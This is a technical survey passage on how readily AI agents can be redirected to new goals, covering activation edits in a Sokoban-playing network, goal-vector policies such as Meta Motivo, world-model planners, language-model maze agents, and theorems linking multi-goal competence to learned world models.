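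Random patterns succeeded 31.5% of the time for boxes in the first layer, so the probe patterns' 56.2% is weaker evidence than it would seem without this control. Results for random patterns on the player's path varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some of those patterns must have worked quite well. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent more likely to take the long one. The result for boxes is clearest in the third layer, where the probe patterns succeeded about 20 times as often as the random ones.

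Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits. Weak edits had too little effect, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range. Editing more squares along the long route helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong. A larger budget therefore doesn't guarantee a better result unless it also allows smaller edits.

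In a third experiment, the edits made the network play better. The researchers took 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, none of which the network could solve without extra time. Adding the pattern for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. The edit supplied a missing piece of the plan and the network completed the rest, which is good evidence that the network acts on the plan in its activations.

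### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels in a network of the same design contain its plan, so the plan can be read without a probe. For example, a high activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is there, the player will push it right. They counted 59 of these *path channels* among the network's 96 channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

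To test whether the network needs these channels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current picture. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% when done to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

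They also worked out much of how the network builds the plan. The network first marks squares next to boxes and targets as the beginnings of routes. *Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen the routes one square at a time. A *kernel* is a small grid of weights that computes a square's new activation from the current activations of that square and its neighbours. In a "right" channel, one kernel carries the activation rightwards, continuing a route that starts at a box, and another carries it leftwards, working back from a target. Other kernels pass activation between directions, which lets a route turn, but they are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

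Walls produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase a dead end, so another route can grow. If two routes lead to the same box, the activations for each direction suppress the others until only the strongest remains. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks they trained separately.

The network appears to select whichever route connects first and most strongly, which in normal play is usually the shortest. In one experiment, researchers gave it two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore seems to have no stored penalty for length that an engineer could change to make it prefer long routes.

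Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change single moves. Editing the box and agent channels produced a different chosen move in 88.1% of 10,000 cases, and editing the channels that hold the next action worked in 99.7% of cases. This control is almost perfect, but it covers only one step. Making the network pursue a new goal this way would mean dictating every move, which doesn't test the network's own competence.

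### The goal that stayed the same

Nearly all of these edits changed how the player solved a level but left the success condition the same. In the shortcut levels, the researchers counted any ending as a failure unless the boxes were on the targets.

Other evidence suggests that this goal is deeply built into the network's planning. When Bush and colleagues showed the network boards with no player, where no plan could be carried out, it still formed routes from boxes to targets. It also did so on boards with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on boards with four. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. The network planned flexibly in these tests, but always to get boxes to targets.

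Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer because it has an internal planning process and a learned way of valuing plans. Whether this process counts as general-purpose search depends on the threshold one sets. It could plan very well from boxes to targets and still be useless for anything else, like the navigation program that stores every distance to Seattle. The existing experiments do not measure how many other goals it could plan for.

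*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban, which is why its experimenter turned to Craftax. That seems too pessimistic. Sokoban offers fewer kinds of goals than Craftax, but a box could end up on many different squares, and the player could also do other things with the boxes.

A first experiment could test whether editing the network's activations makes it push a box to a new destination. The experimenter would take levels with only one box left to place, leave the real target in the picture, and choose an empty square that a Sokoban-solving program confirms the box can reach. The edit would make the activations represent the chosen square as the target and the real target as ordinary floor. The experimenter could start with a group of eight channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found mostly mark targets. Copying these channels' values from a run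 in which the target is on the chosen square would keep the edit within the normal range.

This edit may not be enough, because the picture also feeds directly into the path channels, and routes could keep growing from the real target. The experimenter might have to change those inputs as well, but replacing everything the network receives from the picture would amount to showing it a different picture. Moving the target in the picture should work well, because the network trained on 900,000 levels with targets in different places, so it is more informative to measure how much smaller an edit can be and still have the same effect.

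For a baseline, the experimenter can draw the target on the chosen square and measure how often the unedited network gets the box there. Suppose the unedited network succeeds in 95 of 100 levels, random edits of the same size succeed in 5, and the real edit succeeds in 68. Retained competence is then (68 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 0.7. The experimenter should also check that the box stays on the new square, since the game won't end when the box arrives. The vase robot's checks should be repeated too, by blocking the usual route and recording where failed runs end.

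Success would show that the network can deliver a box to many places, but delivering boxes is what it was trained to do. A second goal family should therefore include different kinds of tasks, such as walking the player to a particular square, putting two boxes side by side, or moving every box off its target. The first might be possible with a small edit, because the channels for the player's movement have their own plan-extension kernels. The other two look harder, because putting two boxes side by side has no fixed destination, and clearing the targets would mean starting routes from the squares where the network's routes normally end.

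## Agents designed to accept new goals: goal-vector policies, world-model planners and language models

Nobody designed the maze solver or the Sokoban player to be redirected, so experimenters had to search their activations for a way to redirect them. Other agents take their goal as an input. The goal is a list of numbers in a behavioural foundation model, often a picture of the desired result in a planner that uses a world model, and an instruction in words in a language-model agent. Any sensible measure should rate these agents as highly retargetable, so they are useful reference points. They also show how much competence an agent can lose when given a new goal, even if it was designed to accept one.

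### Policies that take a goal vector

A *behavioural foundation model* is a policy with an extra input, a vector z, typically of a few hundred numbers. Changing z changes the goal while the weights stay fixed. The best-known way to train one is the forward-backward method, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*.

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe the general recipe. Training starts from recordings of an agent moving around its environment, with no rewards attached. From these a network learns *features*, numbers that describe each state, such as how far to the right a robot is. The training program then picks a vector z at random and uses it to make up a reward:

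reward for z in state s = z₁φ₁(s) + z₂φ₂(s) + … + z_dφ_d(s),

where φ₁(s) to φ_d(s) are the d features of state s. It trains the policy to do well on this reward when z is the input, and repeats this for a great many values of z.

A second network predicts how much of each feature the agent will collect after a given action if it then follows the policy for z, with later steps counting for less. The action's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by the matching entry of z. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest value, so it does not need to look ahead when it acts. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such training "pseudo reward-free" because nobody supplies a reward, but training still requires vectors that represent tasks.

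To give the agent a new reward, the user fits z by linear regression. The chosen z is the one that minimises the average, over a set of recorded states, of

(new reward in s − reward for z in s)².

If some z reproduces the new reward exactly, the reward is in the *span* of the features. *TD-JEPA* (2025) explains, for its own version of the method, that the policy for that z is then optimal if training has worked perfectly. For any other reward, the agent pursues an approximation of that reward.

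Suppose the robot on the three-by-three grid has learned only two features, its horizontal position x (−1, 0 or 1 from left to right) and its vertical position y (−1, 0 or 1 from bottom to top). Each square appears equally often in the recordings. The table shows what regression gives for a reward of 1 on a single square and 0 elsewhere.

| Rewarded square | Fitted z | Approximate reward | Where the robot goes |
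|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | (1/6, 1/6) | (x + y)/6 | The top right corner |
| Middle of the right side | (1/6, 0) | x/6 | Any square on the right side |
| Centre | (0, 0) | 0 everywhere | Nowhere in particular |

The first approximation is poor, since it gives the top right corner 1/3 instead of 1, but the corner still has the highest value and the robot goes there. In the second case, three squares tie for the highest value. In the third, the features contain no information about the goal. If the robot starts in the bottom left and stops at the first square with the highest approximate reward, it reaches only the three other corners out of eight possible squares, a range of 0.375. Nine features, one for each square, would raise the range to 1.

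The same problem occurs in real models, which have many more features. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the forward-backward method can be exact for every reward only if z has at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. The small grid has 45 such pairs, and an environment with continuous positions has infinitely many. With fewer entries, the error in the predicted values is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

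The size of that error is a poor measure of competence, though. Multiplying the reward for the centre square by a million multiplies the error by a million, but the robot navigates no worse than before. One has to measure the agent's behaviour to learn how much the approximation harms its performance.

The choice of features therefore affects which goals the agent can accept. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that the simple method of training features to predict the next state's features tends to make them more alike, which shrinks their span. If both of the grid robot's features came to measure horizontal position, nobody could send it upwards. With an added penalty to keep the features distinct, the method matched or beat more complicated ones.

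*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that a designer who knows how likely each task is should optimise the features for those tasks. In this report's notation, the best features depend on the weights w(g), so an agent trained for one goal family may score badly on another of the same size.

Some goals do not fit the format. For example, whether a patrol robot divides its time equally between two rooms depends on the whole pattern of its visits rather than on a sum of rewards for single states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss such goals because it may produce only policies that always take the same action in the same state. It proposes a variant that also learns policies with some randomness.

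### Scores against specialists

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) gives the most informative comparison with specialists. Its model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body with 24 rigid parts. The training method is a version of the forward-backward method that also pushes the policy towards recorded human movements.

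The researchers tested Meta Motivo on 45 rewards (such as moving in a given direction), 50 poses, and imitating recorded motions. For each reward and pose, they trained a specialist from scratch with TD3, a standard algorithm, and kept the best of five training runs. They also trained specialists on individual motions. The table gives Meta Motivo's scores as a percentage of the specialists'.

| Test | Model with 25 million weights | Model with 288 million weights |
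|---|---|---|
| Rewards: average reward | 61% | 72% |
| Poses: closeness to the pose | 69% | 84% |
| Poses: success in reaching it | 48% | 67% |
| New motions: closeness to the motion | 80% | 96% |
| New motions: success in following it | 88% | 89% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the smaller model reaches 73.4% of the specialists' performance. To get this figure, they average seven scores, four of which are for imitating motions because they count motions from the training set separately from new ones. Giving rewards, poses and motions equal weight lowers the average to about 68%. As in Craftax, the weighting of the goals affects how retargetable the agent looks.

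These percentages include the score that random behaviour would earn, so they may overstate the model's performance. But the reward scores may understate how well it did what people wanted. When 50 people watched clips of both agents on the reward tasks, they judged that the two succeeded about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83% of comparisons and the specialist's in 4%. The specialist earned more reward partly by moving in unnatural ways that the reward did not penalise.

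Meta Motivo did worse on goals unlike the recorded movements, such as moving along the ground. It senses only its own body, so no z could make it walk around a table or pick up a cup.

Changing z is a small intervention. If z has 256 entries of 16 bits each, it takes 4,096 bits, while the policy network has millions of weights. For a single pose, the forward-backward method turns the target pose directly into a z. For a general reward, someone must first provide a set of states labelled with their rewards. Bagot and Lefort (2026) point out in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* that this is a large assumption. An agent in an unfamiliar job would normally have to discover the rewards by trial and error. Bagot and Lefort propose exploring with the model's own policies, choosing each z to balance learning about the reward against obtaining it. The experience needed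 to find z then counts towards the effort of retargeting the agent.

### Better goals that the regression misses

A low score may mean that no z produces the wanted behaviour, or that the regression gave the wrong z. Sikchi and colleagues tested this by adjusting z through practice on the new task while keeping the policy's weights fixed. They used four behavioural foundation models and 64 tasks, including the 45 humanoid rewards.

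A few tens of practice episodes improved performance by 10% to 40%. In the most reliable method, the agent tries several slightly different vectors from the same starting point and moves z towards those that earned the most reward. This improved performance on the humanoid by about 40% within 20 episodes. The models therefore contained better policies than the regression had found, just as the image generators in Vafa and colleagues' experiment could produce pictures that users failed to get.

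An agent that starts with a retained competence of 0.6 and improves by 40% reaches 0.84, so it meets a required level of 0.8 only if the budget allows for practice. The method also needs to reset the environment to chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot.

Updating the whole policy worked much worse than the smaller, targeted change. On the humanoid, performance collapsed within a few steps and did not recover quickly. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that continuing to train several such models on a task did not consistently improve performance after 250,000 steps of new experience.

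Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, identified one reason why regression picks a bad z. Regression fits the reward on average, so common states count for more than rare ones, even if the rare ones matter most. In the grid robot example, suppose the top right corner gives a reward of 10, the bottom left gives 1, and the other squares give nothing. If all squares appear equally often in the recordings, the fitted z is (1.5, 1.5) and the robot goes to the top right. If the bottom left appears 1,000 times as often as each other square, both entries of z become about −0.49. The approximate reward is then highest in the bottom left, so the robot stays there and gets a tenth of the reward available in the top right.

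Tu and colleagues adjusted z so that states with high rewards also get high approximate rewards, while keeping z close to the regression's answer. This needs no practice in the environment, and it improved performance on 42 of the 45 humanoid tasks. They proved that the reward an agent loses because of a bad approximation is at most the largest error in the approximate reward multiplied by a measure of how much the agent's distribution of time across states differs from the optimal one. If the agent spends its time in the right places anyway, the loss is zero, as in the first row of the grid table.

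Choosing a better z does not solve every task. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) compared four ways of choosing z on a benchmark of simulated robots. For a four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze, the standard method already succeeded 95% of the time with one set of recordings. For a robot arm that had to move two cubes, none of the four methods succeeded more than 3% of the time. The model may have lacked the skill altogether, although an untried method could still find a z that works.

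These two studies compare ways of choosing z with each other, not with specialists. They show that experimenters are getting better performance from the models, but not how much competence is still missing.

### New rewards in a familiar environment

All the models so far faced new goals in the environment where they had trained. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) varied the goals and the environment separately. Its main test was a grid in which each cell pays a different reward, and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. Shuffling the rewards gives a new goal, while shuffling which cells are next to each other gives a new environment, where an agent that has learned the old layout can no longer predict where a move will take it. The agent had six attempts at each task.

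With a fixed layout, behavioural foundation models adapted to new rewards, even as the number of rewards grew. Their performance collapsed when they were trained on several layouts. By contrast, agents trained with rewards on many tasks generalised well only if their training had included both many layouts and many rewards.

The models failed because nothing in their input identified the current layout, so they learned a compromise between the actions that suit each layout. Grigsby and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a simulated humanoid that had to imitate motions. A model trained with varying wind and gravity had 13% higher tracking error, within the range of conditions it had trained on, than a model trained without that variation. Adding a network that infers the conditions from recent experience cut the difference to 4%.

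They then combined this network with ordinary training on rewards. In one experiment, the resulting agent trained on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies, and its only outside reward was for walking forwards. On walkers it had never controlled, it could learn to walk backwards or crouch by adjusting z, whereas an agent trained only on the walking reward could not. But it failed on five robot-arm manipulation tasks of kinds it had not trained on, although it did learn to move the arm to new target positions in the same five environments.

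Unlike the navigation program that stores every distance to Seattle, a behavioural foundation model is more like a compressed table of the routes between all places on one map. It accepts almost any destination, but a new map makes the table useless. Experimenters who report a retargetability score therefore need to state how much the environment varied as well as which goals they tried. A test on a single layout cannot distinguish stored routes from an ability to work out new ones, even if the agent reaches every goal.

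### Planners over a frozen world model

A planner can work out its route afresh each time, using a world model to predict what its actions will do. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, studied planners built on LeWM, a world model that predicts images in compressed form. Its weights are frozen, meaning that they no longer change. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner repeats these steps:

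1. It converts the current image and the goal image into vectors.
2. It proposes many sequences of five actions.
3. The world model predicts the vector that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner carries out the sequence whose predicted vector is closest to the goal's, and then looks again.

To redirect the agent, the user replaces the goal picture. The model still predicts the same outcome for each sequence of actions, but the planner ranks those outcomes by their distance from the new picture. This is close to the vase robot with a destination in memory, except that the destination is a picture.

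The agent may still fail to reach the new goal, because the route can begin by leading away from it. A vase robot facing a windowsill on the other side of a wall has to turn round and leave by the door. If it can plan only a few steps ahead and judges each plan by the remaining distance to the windowsill, it will reject every plan that starts towards the door.

Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen even with perfect predictions and perfect short-range search. In their example, an agent moves along the curve y = x², starting between x = −1.5 and x = −1, and its goal is the point (2, 4). The squared distance to the goal is about 15.3 at x = −1.5 and rises to about 20.6 as the agent moves right, before it starts to fall. Five actions can move the agent by at most 0.625 in x, which is too little to get past the rise, so staying still always looks best and the agent never leaves.

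They solve this by giving the planner a nearer target. They search the recordings used to train the world model for a stretch that begins with an image similar to the current one and ends with an image similar to the goal. The planner then aims for the image five actions into that stretch, and picks a new target after each short sequence of actions.

The experiment used four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, with 128 goals for each. Every goal was an image from the same recording as the starting image, 100 to 150 actions later, so all the goals were achievable. The table gives the average success rates. For the disturbed starts, the agent first carried out five unrelated actions.

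| Method | Normal starts | Disturbed starts |
|---|---|---|
| Search towards the final goal | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Search towards a nearby recorded image | 59.8% | 55.1% |
| Replay of the best-matching recorded actions, with no predictions | 83.0% | 65.6% |
| World model chooses among eight recorded sequences, aiming for a nearby image | 83.8% | 72.3% |

On every task, two rounds of search towards a nearby image succeeded more often than 30 rounds towards the final goal. In the block-pushing task, all 89 successful runs with nearby targets involved a detour, and 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal as the target ended with the agent barely moving.

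An experimenter who tried only the first method would have concluded that the agent can reach about one goal in eleven. The world model could support at least six times as many, so the low score was mostly due to how the planner used the goal.

The nearby targets also contain part of the plan, as did the second destination written halfway through for the grid robot. The method requires storing between 8,000 and 16,688 recorded episodes for each task, although a tenth of them gave almost the same result. It was also given the number of actions between the start and the goal in the original recording, which a user with a new goal would not usually know.

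The third row of the table serves as a control. Replaying recorded actions worked almost as well from normal starts as letting the world model choose among them, so the recordings already contained much of the competence. The world model helped more after a disturbance, especially in the block-pushing task, where it raised the success rate from 18.0% to 47.7%. The second row is better evidence of planning because the recordings there supplied only images, and the planner had to find the actions.

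Accurate predictions do not guarantee specialist performance either. Tirinzoni and colleagues gave a planner direct access to the humanoid's simulator, which made its predictions exact. The planner earned about 71% of the specialists' average reward, compared with 61% for the smaller Meta Motivo. Planning an episode took at least 30 minutes, while Meta Motivo completed one in 12 seconds, including the time to compute z.

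### Language models that follow instructions

A language-model agent accepts any goal that a user can put into words, which allows far more goals than a vector or a picture does. The GenCtrl experiments, which used requests for sentences of a certain length, showed that accepting an instruction doesn't guarantee carrying it out.

Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated text maps, was less competent on harder layouts. They tested five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid, for 3,000 runs in all. The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. The instruction was the same throughout, so its length does not indicate how well the agent will do.

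To look for the goal inside the network, they then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason about its move. On medium-sized grids, the best probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly. It placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even on the largest grids. A linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares, so the model does not seem to store its map in a form as simple as the Sokoban player's.

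This blurred map may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe read from the activations. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, because two of the four moves often lead towards a goal. The result still suggests that the agent sometimes pursued the right goal using an inaccurate map. If a redirected agent fails in this way, it needs a better map, and changing its goal again would not help.

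The activations also contained some information about future moves. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before reasoning, the probe also predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore had at least a rough plan before it started to reason in words.

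In a preliminary experiment, Arghal and colleagues also tried to redirect the agent by copying in activations from a run where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This changed the agent's choice of move only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the positions of the map's text or at the last position before the answer. Edits to a single layer had no effect at the positions they tried.

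Neither successful edit reveals much about how the language model represents its goal. Replacing every layer's activations for the map is nearly the same as showing the model another map, and replacing activations just before the answer may only copy a decision the model has already made. In the maze solver, by contrast, changing one activation was enough to redirect the mouse part of the time. The small maze solver looks more retargetable than the language model when measured by the size of the internal edit, but less retargetable when measured by the range of goals one can state in the input.

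### What a short prompt reveals about cost

On a 15-by-15 text map, changing the goal means moving one symbol, and choosing one of 225 squares takes 7.8 bits. That is far too little information to encode routes through many different maps, so the skill must come from the weights and the computation the model does when it runs.

The length of the prompt does not show what that skill consists of. "Play misère noughts and crosses" is a short instruction, but it works only if the model has already learned that the player who makes three in a row loses in this version. Its training data may also have included good strategies for the game. The prompt may only identify something already in the weights, like the number that selects one of a robot's stored tables of moves. The model acquired the skill during training, and the prompt's length does not measure how much training that took.

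A goal that the model is unlikely to have seen before gives a better test. For example, an experimenter could keep the same board but change the rule so that the first player to fill a two-by-two block wins. This goal can be stated in one sentence without any advice on how to play. The board is small enough for a program to work out perfect play, and therefore the best achievable score from each position. The experimenter could then compare the model's results on the new game with its results on the familiar one.

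If the model does well with the rule alone, it has worked out how to pursue a goal it probably never practised. If it also needs examples of good moves, the prompt supplies some of the competence, and the experimenter should count those examples as part of the intervention. The length of the model's reasoning also matters. If the model needs ten times as much reasoning for the new rule, redirecting it takes more computation, even if the prompt is equally short.

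## What competence across many goals proves about an agent's internal model

An agent that does well on many different goals has probably learned how its environment works, not just which moves to make. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalized this intuition in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if such an agent is good enough, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out the probabilities that govern how its environment changes.

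### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other. When the agent takes an action, fixed *transition probabilities* determine how likely each next state is. A table of all these probabilities is a complete world model because it is enough to simulate the environment.

A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". It can also include alternative lists, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The *goal depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest list.

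The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would succeed 40% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 30% of the time. A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* receives its goal as an input and meets this standard for every goal of depth n or less. Its range over those goals is therefore 1 at a retained competence of 1 − δ, with the best achievable score as the baseline.

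Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and goals of depth n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent is perfect (δ = 0) and 0.10 if it is half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5). At δ = 0.9 the bound rises to 0.22, and the agent would have to handle goals of depth 1,001 to bring it back to 0.07.

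The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.01, it still allows an error of 0.014, which is larger than p, for a perfect agent at depth 101. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is imperfect or handles only limited depths may not have learned about unlikely transitions at all. For the vase robot, the vase slipping out of its grip might be one such transition.

### How a choice reveals a probability

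Suppose the robot's surroundings include a sticky door that opens with probability p each time the robot pushes it. The experimenter gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the red button, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't change the odds, so it can only pick the alternative more likely to succeed, and its first action commits it to that choice. Blue is the better choice when k is small, and red is better when k is large. The experimenter raises k step by step and records the value at which the robot first presses red.

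If p is 0.3, the chance of at most 14 openings is 45% and the chance of at most 15 is 57%. A perfect robot therefore presses blue for k = 14 and red for k = 15, and dividing 15 by 50 gives the correct probability. If δ is 0.5, the robot may pick the worse option as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 14, 15 or 16, giving an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32. The theorem allows an error of 0.09 here, so the bound can be quite loose.

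Pressing the button is one subgoal. Each push adds two more, the first for reaching the door and pushing it and the second for the outcome, so a goal with fifty pushes has depth 101. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model. Although the theorem assumes competence on all goals up to depth n, the proof needs only about n of them for each transition.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that simpler goals are enough. The robot can choose between two goals: the door opens several times in a row, or it stays shut several times in a row. If a perfect robot chooses three failures in a row over one opening, but one opening over four failures in a row, then p, the probability that the door opens, must lie between about 0.28 and 0.32. With goals like these, the error shrinks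 in proportion to (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n in the original bound.

Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. This limit is necessary because a robot that picks a button by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

A further extension, to environments that the agent can't fully see, shows how little planning these goals require. Once the robot has pressed a button, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually return to the door often enough. For a goal of depth 101, the robot therefore only has to know p and do the arithmetic to compare two probabilities, rather than plan 101 steps. A deadline would make navigation matter, but Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold with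 one.

### Immediate goals and the first experiment

Richens and colleagues proved a contrasting result for agents that pursue only immediate goals, which the agent must achieve with its next move. Even if an agent is perfect at all of these, its choices put no limits on any individual transition probability, because it only has to know which action is more likely to work. If it pushes a door instead of pulling it, pushing must be at least as likely to work, but the chances of success could be 90% and 80%, or 9% and 8%. A range of 1 over a family of immediate goals is therefore no evidence of a world model, however large the family.

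The experiments tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
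| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Goals deeper than 100 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the remaining error came from the agent itself. The method recovers what the agent has learned, including its mistakes.

The agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered accurate probabilities when the *average* failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives a theorem for this case that uses the average failure rate over a chosen set of diagnostic goals instead of the worst failure rate.

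An important limitation of the experiment is that it did not test whether an agent built without a world model would acquire one. The agents were model-based, and their model was a table of transition probabilities. Recovering that table still tested the method, because the method used only the agents' choices.

### Why no imperfect agent is good at every goal

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against expecting an agent to meet a single failure rate δ on all goals. Their proof concerns deterministic Markov agents, which always take the same action in the same state when pursuing a given goal and have no memory of earlier steps. If such an agent is imperfect at even one goal, then for any δ below 1 there is a deeper goal on which its failure rate exceeds δ.

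In the proof, the agent must repeat the goal it is bad at, returning to the start each time. Suppose it is 95% as likely to succeed at each attempt as the best possible agent. Over 14 repetitions, its relative chance of succeeding every time falls to 0.95^14, or 49%, which is below the 50% that a failure rate of 0.5 requires. After 90 repetitions, it is below 1%.

The argument assumes that the agent attempts each repetition of the goal as if it were the only one. An agent with memory might learn from its first few attempts and do better on the rest.

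This result limits what the first theorem can show. Richens and colleagues observe that for any fixed δ below 1, the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate as n grows. But the agent in the example can't keep δ fixed as n grows. If each repetition adds two subgoals, the agent's relative chance of success shrinks exponentially while n grows linearly. For p = 0.5, the best error limit the theorem could give for this agent is about 0.19, at a depth of around 40. The limit gets worse at greater depths.

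Requiring competence on all goals is also uninformative, because an agent that completely fails one obscure goal gets the same δ of 1 as an agent that fails every goal. Measuring range over a chosen goal family distinguishes the two agents.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues instead ask which individual transitions an agent has learned. In their version of the door test, the robot chooses between having the door open exactly r times in m pushes and exactly r + 1 times. If its failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

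1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

With p = 0.5, 50 pushes and δ = 0.01, the two terms are about 0.010 and 0.003, so the new bound is about 0.013. The earlier theorem gives 0.071 for goals of the same depth. With δ = 0.2, the new bound rises to 0.10, while the old one is 0.08. Deeper goals can't reduce the second term because it doesn't depend on the number of pushes. The new bound is therefore much better for nearly perfect agents but can be worse for others.

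The experiment showed the same pattern. Lu and colleagues used ten agents that planned with models learned from 4,000 random steps, again with 20 states and 5 actions. At δ = 0.01 and 100 trials, their bound was 0.0035 above the actual average error, and the older bound was 0.053 above it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement because both formulas use 100, even though that number represents trials in one and subgoals in the other. At δ = 0.15 and 300 or more trials, the older bound was closer to the actual error.

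Most transitions failed the test at δ = 0.01, where 26% passed with 25 trials and 7.3% passed with 100. Relaxing δ to 0.15 raised the pass rates to 53.5% and 40.2%, respectively.

To certify a transition, the experimenter must know its true probability, or have a good estimate of it, and check that the agent's choices are consistent with it. This is practical in a simulator but not in an unfamiliar environment. The check also partly explains why the certified transitions had smaller errors than the rest, since it selected transitions where the agent's choices already fit the true probability. Because the check covers only the agent's first action, a robot that pressed the right button and then stood still would pass.

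Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a maze of 625 squares so that the agent's route ran mostly through certified transitions. They also placed a pen and paper where the route did not run mostly through certified transitions. The agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door, but it kept walking into walls and often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This suggests that the certificates can indicate where an agent will be reliable, although two tasks are not much evidence.

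An agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell why it failed. Lu and colleagues argue that one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The agent might have learned that false model, or it might have the right model and plan badly.

### Containing a model and using one

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, looked for world models in agents that were not built with one. Their agents learned *Q-values*, estimates of how much future reward each action will bring for a given goal. The extraction method, P-learning, searches for the transition probabilities that would make these estimates consistent with one another. It needs the Q-values and the rewards, whereas the earlier methods need only the agent's choices.

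A list of values can contain a map. Suppose the navigation program that stores every distance to Seattle also stores, for each turn, the distance that will remain at the next junction. If no two junctions are exactly the same distance from Seattle, an outsider can match each turn to the junction it leads to and reconstruct the whole road network. Letcher and colleagues proved that when the outcome of every action is certain and the number of states is finite, the values for a single goal are generally enough for this kind of reconstruction. A separate route finder could use the reconstructed map to plan a trip to Denver, but the original program would still navigate to Seattle.

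They found something similar in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained an agent on just four goals, all concerning the arm's position, and extracted its world model. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at making the joints turn at particular speeds. So the agent's network contained enough information for goals it had never practised. But to use that information, the researchers had to extract the model and train a new policy. That is a large intervention, so the experiment doesn't show that a small edit could redirect the original agent to those goals.

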